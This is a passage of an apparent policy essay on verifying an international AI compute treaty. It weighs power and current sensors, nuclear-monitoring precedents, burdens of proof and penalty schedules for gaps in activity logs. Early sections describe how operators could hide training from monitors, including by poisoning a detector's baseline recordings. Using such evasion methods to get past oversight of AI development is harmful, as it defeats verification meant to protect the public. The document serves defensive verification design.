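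Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that a power meter can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chips' capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the number format of the declared work, and hidden work can use a faster one. An A100 handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers common in training, so if the declared work takes half the time, 8-bit work in the other half can match a full period of 16-bit work. The 1.16 is a deliberately pessimistic bound that real hardware may never reach, but they also found that a schedule using the same energy as honest work could hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. A charge at 40% of rated speed is already slightly below that, so power readings alone don't justify reducing it.

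The bound falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues consider, which include re-running the declared work while observing the chips' operating state. That is about 15% of the charge, so a five-hour gap would count the same as 44 minutes at the full charge. But the verifier can re-run the work only if the operator still has the programs and data, and the verifier also needs separate evidence that the work took place. The meter is more effective when a site claims to have been idle, because declared work provides most of the cover for hidden work.

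A sensor that recognises the type of work might help more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. The method trains a model only on recordings of the work the operator has declared, in this case answering users' requests and sitting idle. The model gives each five-second stretch of new data a higher score the less it resembles those recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of further recordings of declared work exceed, and an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed it.

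Kimpson hid short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary requests. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, which makes the low rate less reassuring. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a probe each would send the verifier about 27,000 false alarms a day.

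These results look much better than those for the power meter, but the two studies measure different things. The power-meter study calculates how much work could escape in the worst case, when the operator adapts everything it controls. Kimpson's later study tests whether training looks different from the declared work. It used a small model on one chip and five ways of disguising training, none of which Kimpson adjusted to beat the monitor. The monitor was also in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, because an alarm means only that the work didn't match the declaration.

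The method depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record the idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so they will soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model while they record, the monitor can fail without their noticing. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the threshold was enough to hide one type of concealed training completely, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work. Testing the monitor with obvious training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still caught more than 99% of such training.

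A treaty could let such a sensor reduce the charge for a gap, but only if inspectors had first supervised the recordings over several days and tested the monitor with training disguised as declared work. Because the experiment was so small, it would be wiser at first to reduce the charge modestly than to cancel it. An operator that refused to let inspectors supervise the recordings would get no reduction.

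## Loss of continuity of knowledge when states stop sending monitoring data

A gap allowance suits faults that last hours or days. States have also stopped sending monitoring data for months or years, usually by open decision. Nuclear inspectors then lose what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence about something they have already checked. They can later repair only some breaks in the chain.

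### Measuring again or finding the old evidence

Inspectors can measure the uranium in a drum, close it with a tamper-evident seal and point a camera at it. When they return months later, they can check the seal and the footage, which is quicker than measuring the uranium again. A broken seal doesn't prove that somebody took the uranium. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA explains that inspectors resolve such anomalies by verifying the material itself. This works because they only need to know what the drum contains now.

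A camera in a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shows how many parts the workshop produces. If the camera is off for a month, inspectors can search the building afterwards and still not know how many parts left it.

The verifier can repair a gap if evidence from the missing period survives and can be authenticated, or if inspecting the site in its present state is enough to answer the question; otherwise, the gap is permanent.

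After a gap in an activity log, inspectors can recount a data center's chips. But the MIRI draft limits the computation that goes into a training run, and past computation is harder to check because the trained model may be the only thing it leaves behind. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures where verifying nuclear material again would be difficult. By that standard, an AI treaty needs a second source of evidence wherever it relies on a log.

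### Silent stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear tests, including stations that collect radioactive particles from the air. The Independent noted that the host countries operate the stations. On August 10, the two Russian stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting.

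Other stations also stopped sending data. According to Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, only two of Russia's seven stations were sending data by August 13. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, counted six stations, four of which had gone silent. Russian officials told the CTBTO they had "communication and network issues".

The timing made people suspicious. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Dubna and Kirov went offline just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation posted by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, cited experts who didn't believe it was chance. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of how likely such a coincidence would be. For example, if each of seven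 stations were independently offline 5% of the time, at least five would be offline together about 1/170,000 of the time. This makes a coincidence of separate faults very unlikely. A fault in a shared network could take them all offline, but the stations seem to have stopped over several days, which fits a single broken link less well.

The test-ban treaty had not entered into force, so no state could demand an inspection under it, and the CTBTO could do little except ask. Its staff contacted the station operators, and two stations had resumed sending data by August 20. The organisation did not comment that day on the other two stations it had reported silent.

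Evidence can survive a broken network link. These stations draw air through a filter and measure what it catches, so an operator can send stored readings later or have a laboratory examine the filter, although short-lived isotopes will have decayed. Resuming transmission does not fill the gap unless the operator also supplies the data from the missing days.

Russia may also have been hiding something that wasn't a violation. The explosion was not a nuclear test, so the treaty's text didn't prohibit it. A state could similarly interrupt an activity log to protect a secret but lawful military job. A verifier could therefore be right that a gap was deliberate but wrongly conclude that the state was hiding a violation.

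### The recordings that stayed in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran limited its nuclear program and accepted much more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then dropped its commitments step by step. In a letter of February 15, 2021, which the IAEA (2021) reproduced, Iran announced that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" on February 23.

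Two days before that deadline, the two sides postponed the damage by agreeing to a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" of up to three months, announced in a joint statement that the IAEA published. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, noted that the understanding's technical annex was not public. The IAEA's June 2022 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes how the arrangement worked. The agency's cameras and other instruments kept recording, and inspectors serviced them every three months. The recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seals. The agency hoped to use them to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the JCPOA.

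The parties kept the arrangement going for more than 15 months. It gave the IAEA no current information, but it meant that the gap, which would otherwise have been permanent, could still be filled as long as the instruments worked and the recordings survived.

In June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj that had four IAEA cameras. Iran removed the cameras, and when inspectors saw them on September 4, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. Bloomberg (2021) quoted the agency's finding that the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remnants. Later in September Iran refused inspectors access to the workshop. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) called the refusal contrary to the agreed terms.

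In December Iran agreed to let the IAEA install new cameras. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he doubted that the footage was simply missing, the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder reported. An Iranian official replied that the attack had destroyed the memory, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Either account would explain why a camera had no footage. The new cameras recorded what happened after they were installed, but the IAEA couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the months before.

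On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA that the equipment installed under the JCPOA would be removed. By June 11 inspectors had removed 27 cameras, along with a device that measured enrichment at Natanz and one that measured heavy water flow at Khondab. They stored the equipment on site under seal. About 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

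The IAEA's assessments of what it could still recover became steadily worse:

- **Before the removal.** The loss at Karaj already ruled out full continuity of knowledge about centrifuge parts made since February 2021. But the agency could still have checked whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving recordings.
- **June 9, 2022.** The agency thought it might still manage this check if it could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks.
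- **September 7, 2022.** More than 12 weeks had passed. In the IAEA's next *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran supplied every record and the sealed data proved complete and accurate.
- **September 3, 2025.** In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency stated that it could not restore its knowledge of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate.

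The window of three to four weeks is presumably based on how much a workshop can make in that time. An AI treaty would have to set a much shorter window for a large site, which could complete a prohibited run in days or hours.

### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

IAEA inspectors visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured its uranium until June 2025. Israel began attacking several of Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for safety by the end of the month. On July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which prolonged the gap in monitoring that the attacks and the inspectors' withdrawal had started.

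The IAEA estimated that on June 13 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors could measure this stock again, unlike the old centrifuge production. Under the plan described in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran would submit a special report on the damaged facilities and their material, and inspectors would then verify it. By July 30, the agency already considered verification overdue under its usual goals for timely detection.

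Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo on September 9, 2025. That autumn, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant and four other undamaged facilities, but none of the damaged ones. On November 20, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In February 2026 it told the agency that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28.

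The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, reports that the agency could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors had just visited Bushehr, but Iran had provided no information about its other declared sites, or access to them, in that reporting period. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but such images can't show what the vehicles carry.

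Fear of attack is a serious reason for Iran to withhold information, but it does not fully explain what is missing. The agency counted 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not affected, and a written account of the uranium would not have required anyone to visit a damaged building. But a precise list of locations could help an attacker choose targets. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a state said that its activity log helped a rival find data centers to bomb.

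The situation had not improved by November 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan and didn't know exactly where it was. Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, the day before the attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran promised to resume its safeguards obligations once legal and actual conditions allowed. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who expected no change in cooperation while the situation lasted.

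### New START and the databases that never came

New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, according to the American radio station WDEZ. Every March and September, each side had to give the other a comprehensive database of its nuclear forces and facilities (US State Department, 2023). They also notified each other when a weapon's status or location changed, and inspected each other's bases.

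President Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023 that Russia was suspending New START, and blamed Western support for Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* notes that the treaty has no provision for suspension. Putin nevertheless signed the suspension into law on February 28, and on March 28 Washington confirmed that Russia had stopped sending data and notifications.

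The United States rejected Russia's suspension of New START as legally invalid and took countermeasures, described in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It withheld its own database in March. From June 1 it also withheld notifications and technical data from missile launches, and refused inspections on its territory. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* described these steps as reversible. The United States continued to notify Russia of ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement, and on May 15 it published its weapon totals, a small part of what the database would have contained.

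The countermeasures didn't get Russia to resume sending data. Six exchanges were due between the suspension and the treaty's end in February 2026. If Russia had delivered only the last of them, in September 2025, and allowed inspections, the United States could have learned how large the Russian force was at that time without the other five. New START limited the number of weapons each side had deployed, so a new count would have provided most of the information that mattered. No further database was due after the treaty ended.

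In the meantime, the Pentagon repeatedly said it saw no change in Russia's strategic forces. Satellites can detect new silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't count the warheads inside a missile. They would be even less useful for an AI treaty, because a data center looks much the same from above whichever model it is training.

Withholding data in return would also do more lasting harm under an AI treaty. Both governments' logs would then have gaps, and counting chips later couldn't reveal the computation missing from either log. Responding with a penalty other than withholding data would avoid this.

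Russia announced its suspension, and Iran announced its decisions in 2021 and 2022. Of these cases, only the stations that stopped transmitting and the missing Karaj footage involved a claimed fault or accidental loss. A treaty therefore has to prepare for a party that openly refuses to send its data as well as for one that invents an outage.

### When the monitored party holds the evidence

The Iranian arrangement resembles Cankaya's design, in which network taps hash the traffic of a data center while the monitored party keeps the plaintext. Both let a state keep sensitive data at home for possible use later. They differ in what the verifier has in the meantime:

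| | Iran, February 2021 to June 2022 | Network taps with hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept by the state | Recordings under IAEA seals | Plaintext of the traffic |
| Evidence held by the verifier | None of the new recordings | A hash of each batch |
| Test for later changes | Inspect the seals and authenticate the recordings | Hash the plaintext and compare |
| When a loss comes to light | At a visit to the site | At the next challenge for that batch |
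| If the state refuses to release the evidence | The verifier can't see what happened | The verifier knows which batches it can't check |

If the camera at Karaj had sent the agency a hash of every hour of footage, the agency could have identified missing hours and detected any changes to the footage Iran handed over. But the hashes wouldn't have shown what the camera recorded or forced Iran to hand over missing footage.

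A single copy stored on the monitored party's premises is also exposed to any attack or fire there. In June 2022 inspectors stored recordings from the Tehran Research Center and two workshops at Isfahan at those locations. Three years later the airstrikes hit a building at the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan, though the recordings may have survived.

A neutral country could hold an encrypted second copy of the monitoring data while the monitored party kept the key. The evidence would then survive a fire that destroyed the original, but the monitored party could still refuse to decrypt it. The parties could prevent this by splitting the key among three other states so that any two could reconstruct it. But two of them could then conspire to read the data, and a government would hardly accept that for military work.

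The amount of data is another obstacle. If a tap handled an average of 100 gigabits a second, the plaintext would grow by about 1.1 petabytes a day. Storing all of it for the 472 days the Iranian arrangement lasted would take about 510 petabytes. Cankaya would instead let the monitored party keep the means to reproduce the traffic, which should take much less space. The activity log is far smaller than the traffic. At one kilobyte each, the 876,000 padded records a year in the earlier example would fill less than a gigabyte, so keeping an encrypted copy abroad is much more practical for the log.

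Frequent challenges would reduce both the amount of data stored and the danger of refusal. In Iran, the release of the recordings depended on a political agreement that was never reached. A treaty could instead require the monitored party to open a random sample every week, regardless of other disputes. A refusal would then be known within days, when only about a week of evidence was at stake. The party could delete the rest after passing the week's test, but then nobody could reopen that week if a suspicion arose later. Keeping a smaller random selection for several years would be a reasonable compromise.

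### A procedure for recovering from a gap

When a monitored party is willing to resume, a treaty needs an agreed way to recover as much as possible. No published AI treaty draft appears to contain one. The following five steps combine the IAEA's requirements after June 2022 with the tools described earlier:

1. **Deliver the buffered records.** The monitored party hands over every record its equipment stored during the gap, marks them as late, and signs a list of whatever it has lost. This restores an account of the period, although at this stage it is only the party's own.
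2. **Connect the logs.** The party signs a new checkpoint that includes the late records, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the verifier received. This restores confidence that nobody has changed the records from before the gap. It doesn't make the late records true.
3. **Match the records against independent evidence.** The verifier compares them with hashes from the tap, electricity meters and any other sources it has, and asks the party to re-run a random selection of jobs. This restores knowledge of the hours that the evidence covers.
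4. **Inspect the site again.** Inspectors count the chips, check the taps and their seals, read the meters on the spot, and look for new cables that bypass the taps. This restores knowledge of the site's present condition, but mostly not of its past.
5. **Set a new baseline.** Both sides sign a statement of what equipment is there, which hours they accept as explained, and which remain unexplained. This restores a starting point for future monitoring.

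The first two steps must come before the third. If the verifier revealed that its meter readings from Tuesday had survived but those from Wednesday had not, a dishonest party could write accurate records for Tuesday and invent them for Wednesday. Once the party has signed a checkpoint over its records, it can't change them to fit the surviving readings.

For example, suppose that a site with 10,000 chips goes silent for 72 hours. The tap also loses its connection, but it has a battery and a memory, and it later delivers 66 of the 72 hourly batches of hashes. The missing six date from a power failure that outlasted the battery. The party produces plaintext that matches 63 of the 66 delivered batches, and has lost the other three to a disk fault. When inspectors read the meters, they find that the chips had no power for four of the six hours missing from the tap. At the assumed speeds, the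 remaining uncertainty shrinks as follows:

| Stage | Unexplained hours | Computation that could fit into them |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the procedure | 72 | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Records delivered | 72 | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP |
| New checkpoint connected to the old one | 72 | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Records matched against the tap's hashes | 9 | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Site inspected and meters read | 5 | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
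| New baseline signed | 5 | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, carried forward |

The gap was just long enough for a prohibited run from scratch. After the procedure, the hours still unaccounted for were enough for only about 7% of such a run, though even that could put an approved run over the limit. Most of the improvement comes from the tap's memory, since the meters alone would have accounted for only the hours when the chips had no power.

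The verifier re-runs a sample because a matching hash doesn't show what kind of work the traffic belonged to. If a prohibited run occupied 20 of the 63 matched hours and the verifier re-ran ten hours chosen at random, it would have over a 98% chance of picking at least one of the 20. That would expose the run, assuming that re-running an hour's work always reveals a false description.

The signed baseline must not excuse earlier gaps in the log. If it declared the log complete from that day, a party could stop logging, finish a run and then cooperate fully with the five steps. The five unexplained hours should therefore stay in the running total of unlogged computation. The verifier should also be able to reopen the matter if it later finds an undeclared model.

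## Who must explain a gap, and what penalties follow

Even a careful recovery can leave hours that nobody can account for, like the five in the last example, so a treaty has to specify which side gets the benefit of the doubt. Cankaya warns that if cheaters can count on a malfunction being accepted as an excuse, the threat of detection will deter them much less. But if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. A hash mismatch might come from an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

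Cankaya wants the parties to find out in advance which false alarms are typical, and to agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that always ends in a finding of "technical error, or malice". Cankaya's draft doesn't include the procedure, and Cankaya asks readers to suggest one. But no procedure can guarantee such a finding, because a destroyed log may leave no evidence either way, so the treaty also needs a rule for gaps that stay unexplained.

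### Three rules for the same outage

Suppose the log of a site with 10,000 chips goes silent for 20 hours while the chips keep running. The state says that a power supply burned out, destroyed the log's disk and cut off the network tap. At the speeds assumed earlier, the chips could have performed 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, well over the illustrative caps. The power supply may simply have failed, the state may have burned it out to hide a training run, or a rival's hackers may have overloaded it. The result depends on who has to prove what:

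| Rule | Honest fault | The state did it | A rival did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier must prove intent | No penalty | No penalty, unless a witness or document turns up | No penalty |
| The monitored party must prove an innocent cause | No penalty if the evidence survives; otherwise a penalty | No penalty if the staged evidence is convincing | A penalty, unless the state can trace the hackers |
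| The gap has consequences whatever the cause | A penalty | A penalty | A penalty for the victim |

The top rule protects honest states completely, but it also lets a state blame almost any gap on a fault. To prove otherwise, the verifier would need evidence of what officials intended, and the state controls nearly all of that evidence.

Requiring the monitored party to prove that a gap was innocent puts the burden on the side that has the equipment, repair records and staff. But a burnt-out power supply doesn't show whether someone caused the failure deliberately. A state that planned the outage would have the part and tidy maintenance records ready for inspectors, while an honest operator might have thrown the part away. The rule also forces a state to reveal how a sensitive site works to prove its innocence.

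Under the last rule, nobody has to establish the cause of a gap, and a state can't gain by inventing one. Chrome has no way to determine intent either, and it applies a similar rule to logs that fail badly. The rule is unfair if the penalty is heavy. In the earlier Bayes example, 49 of the 61 sites with a long gap were honest, so about four in five penalties would be undeserved.

A treaty can combine different rules. It could count missing hours against the training budget whatever the cause, require the party to explain any gap that exceeds a cap, and make the verifier prove its case before accusing a state of cheating. International law already varies the burden of proof in a similar way.

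### Drawing conclusions about a state that holds the evidence

In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had helped somebody else lay them, or had at least known about them. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice set aside the claim that Albania had laid them, for which Britain offered no evidence. It also rejected the claim that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay them, because the evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge.

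The court still had to decide what Albania knew. It held that a state's control over its territory doesn't prove that it knew what happened there, and doesn't shift the burden of proof. But the state can't answer a request for an explanation merely by saying it doesn't know the facts. The other side often can't obtain direct proof, so it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the conclusion leaves "no room for reasonable doubt".

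The court relied on two sets of facts to conclude that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. First, Albanian forces watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May, yet the government never protested about the mines or held an investigation. The second set concerned whether a minelayer could have escaped notice. The court's experts estimated that the work would have taken at least two hours, within about 500 metres of the shore at some points. When they sent a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers could see it from as far as about 1,900 metres away.

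By this reasoning, the verifier could demand an explanation for the 20-hour outage and reject "we don't know" as an answer, but couldn't treat the gap alone as proof of cheating. In the Bayes example, a second gap after an inspected repair raised the probability of cheating to 75%, which is still well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Inspectors could usefully copy the motor ship experiment by burning out an identical power supply to see whether the disk and the tap fail too.

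The World Trade Organization (WTO) dealt with an outright refusal to provide information in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). Brazil claimed that a Canadian state lender had subsidised the sale of regional aircraft by financing a buyer on generous terms. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for the terms. Canada refused because Brazil hadn't yet made out a case and because it considered the panel's safeguards for business secrets inadequate.

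The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. If a party could decide for itself whether the other side had made out a case, it could stop the panel from finding the facts. Canada had also asked for special secrecy procedures, and then asked the Appellate Body to adopt the same procedures it had called inadequate. The panel was therefore entitled to draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion that the withheld information would have hurt Canada. The Appellate Body stressed that such an inference must follow reasonably from all the facts, including the refusal, and is not a punishment.

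Brazil still lost the point because the panel had found too little other evidence to draw the inference. The Appellate Body let that stand, although it said it might well have decided differently. So a verifier can't count on a tribunal to treat a refusal as an admission unless the treaty instructs it to. Under one WTO agreement, a panel in certain subsidy cases "should draw adverse inferences" when a party doesn't cooperate. The panel must also consider advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the party tried to comply.

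The Appellate Body assumed that Canada had the information because Canada never said otherwise. That reasoning doesn't apply to a state that says it lost its records when a disk burnt out, so for lost records the treaty has to rely on the automatic charge.

### Which outages count as an excuse

A state that misses a deadline may plead force majeure, an event beyond its control that makes compliance impossible. The usual definition comes from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under Article 23, the plea requires all of the following:

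1. An irresistible force or an unforeseen event occurred.
2. It was beyond the state's control.
3. It made it materially impossible to meet the obligation, and not merely harder or more expensive.

A plea of force majeure fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state had accepted the risk. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility* (2001), adds that force majeure doesn't cover neglect, and that an easily foreseeable event doesn't count as unforeseen. The accuser normally has to prove a breach, but a state that admits it missed the deadline and offers an excuse has to prove the excuse, since often only that state knows the facts.

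The burnt-out power supply would probably fail this test, because power supplies wear out and a spare log would have kept recording. An earthquake that destroyed both logs might pass, and so might an attack, since the commentary accepts military action by another country as a possible cause. A valid excuse lasts only as long as the impossibility, so a state whose log works again on Wednesday morning has to resume sending checkpoints then.

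Drafters can avoid many of these arguments by using the exception for accepted risks. The treaty could state that each party accepts the risk of power cuts, disk failures, software faults and overloaded databases at its own sites. Under the commentary, this acceptance must be unequivocal, so a general promise to keep a reliable log might not be enough. The articles also leave open whether a state with a valid excuse must still compensate others for their losses. A treaty could therefore keep the charge for missing hours even after an earthquake, although drafters may prefer to be more generous.

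### When a penalty outweighs the gain

A rule about blame deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Cankaya bases the proposed verification system on the covert adversary, a concept from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) describe a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this fits many businesses and governments better than the usual assumptions that a party either follows the rules or attacks at any cost.

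Their protocols guarantee only that other participants will detect attempted cheating with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In one protocol, a participant prepares several scrambled versions of a calculation, and the other opens and checks all but one, chosen at random. With three versions, and each input split into three parts, the deterrence factor is 1/2. With ten versions and ten parts, it is about 9/10. Accepting a moderate risk of undetected cheating makes the protocol much more efficient. A treaty verifier would check a random sample of jobs for the same reason.

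Cankaya states the condition for deterrence as follows:

```
chance of being caught × cost of being caught  >  gain from cheating
```

This assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even when caught. Aumann and Lindell compare that to letting a captured bank robber keep the money, and they also define a stricter version in which a caught cheater gains nothing. If the chance of being caught is 30%, the penalty has to exceed 3.3 times the gain if the cheater keeps it, but only 2.3 times if the cheater loses it. A treaty should assume the higher figure, because a state ordered to delete a model can hide a copy on a single drive.

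A state that leaves a gap in its log should count as caught only if it is penalized. If the verifier has to prove intent, it may notice every gap and still almost never be able to impose a penalty. The treaty could raise the chance of a penalty by making a false explanation a breach in itself. The verifier would then only have to disprove the explanation, such as a claimed power supply problem, and wouldn't have to show what the chips were training. This resembles the Corfu Channel case, in which Britain proved that Albania knew about the mines in its waters but couldn't prove that it had colluded in laying them.

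To compare penalties, we assume that a government values a hidden run as much as 30 days of a site's ordinary training, that chips rent for $2 an hour each, and that inspectors have a 30% chance of exposing a false explanation. The hidden run is then worth $14.4 million at a site with 10,000 chips and $144 million at a site with 100,000.

| Penalty for a false explanation | Expected cost, 10,000 chips | Expected cost, 100,000 chips |
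|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $0.3 million: fails | $0.3 million: fails |
| Fine of $50 million | $15 million: just deters | $15 million: fails |
| Loss of 120 days' training | $17.3 million: deters | $172.8 million: deters |

The $1 million fine would not deter cheating even if inspectors exposed every lie, because it is less than the $1.4 million it would cost to rent 10,000 chips for a run at the MIRI draft's upper limit. The larger fine works only at the smaller site, whereas the penalty of lost training time grows with the size of the site and the price of computing. Losing training time also deprives the cheater of what it wanted, and electricity meters can confirm that the chips are off. A much larger fine could satisfy the same inequality, but the parties would have to keep revising it, and a government may willingly accept the fine in exchange for a lead in AI.

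If the penalty applied only to one site, a state with idle chips could move the work elsewhere and lose little. The treaty should therefore deduct the 120 days from the state's total training budget. Even that might not deter some governments. Daley acknowledges that a large enough lead in AI might give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. If a government believed that one hidden run would bring such a lead, no plausible loss of computing time would outweigh it, and the treaty would have to prevent the run.

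### Fines and deadlines in American state laws

New York and California have already passed laws that set reporting deadlines for AI companies and fine violations. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the financial news site The Paypers, compares the two. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for a report and also sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

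These laws cover incidents at companies, such as a model causing serious harm, and a gap in an activity log would not normally count as one. Their deadlines would be too long for a treaty, and their fines too small. At the assumed speeds, 10,000 chips could finish a prohibited run three hours before New York's deadline, and five such runs before California's. The maximum fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company New York's law covers.

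A government can't explain a gap in a private data center's logs until the company tells it what happened, so each party to the treaty would need a domestic law that makes operators report a logging failure within an hour or so.

### What a state may do if the treaty is silent

If a treaty contained no penalties, the injured state could still take countermeasures under general international law. It could temporarily stop meeting some of its own obligations towards the state that broke the rules, to make that state comply rather than to punish it. Under the International Law Commission's articles, it must normally first demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end once the other state has met its obligations.

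These conditions are hard to apply to a log gap. An unexcused missed checkpoint is itself a breach, so the injured state can respond without proving that anybody trained a model. But its response must be proportionate to the missed checkpoint. If it responds as though a prohibited run had taken place, and none had, it has broken the law itself. *State responsibility* warns that a state relying on its own assessment acts "at its own risk". The commentary also mentions that some countermeasures can't be fully reversed. For example, if a state withholds notice of an activity, giving that notice after the activity is over is useless. Withholding monitoring data, as in the New START dispute, has much the same problem.

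A state that has resumed logging still owes reparation for the breach. It can't restore records that no longer exist, and the verifier would struggle to value the lost information. The treaty could settle this by specifying the charge against the training budget as the agreed reparation.

For a more serious breach, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows suspension or termination. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 60, a breach is material if a state unlawfully repudiates the treaty or violates a rule that is essential to what the treaty is meant to achieve. If one state in a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other can suspend or end all or part of the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A single state can also suspend the treaty for itself if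 the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret training run might well do.

It is unclear whether a 20-hour gap is a material breach under Article 60. The duty to keep a log is surely essential to a treaty that depends on logs, but the article sets no minimum size for a violation. Even one missed hour might be enough on a literal reading, though lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision counts. The parties should therefore write their own definition, which Article 60 allows. Daley expects them to agree beforehand on what a significant breach is and what follows from it.

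The procedure is also too slow. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and normally wait at least three months for objections. In 90 days, 10,000 chips could complete 31 training runs at the MIRI draft's upper limit. The convention exempts "cases of special urgency", but the parties would then argue about whether the case was urgent.

Under Article 61, a state can withdraw on the ground that compliance has become impossible only if something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared, and not if its own breach caused the loss. A burnt-out log would not meet that test. While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 bars the parties from obstructing its resumption. A treaty could state explicitly that both sides must keep recording their logs during a suspension, even if they stop exchanging checkpoints.

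### A ladder of penalties

Special rules that the parties agree on take precedence over general law, so a treaty can replace most of this with a fixed sequence of steps. The sequence below is an illustration for a site with 10,000 chips and doesn't come from any published treaty draft. The hours count from the last checkpoint the verifier received.

| Step | When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
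| Notice | 2 hours | The verifier announces that checkpoints have stopped | Automatic |
| Explanation | By 6 hours | The party signs an account of the cause and a list of running jobs | Automatic |
| Inspection | From 6 hours | Inspectors examine the failed equipment and read the meters | Automatic |
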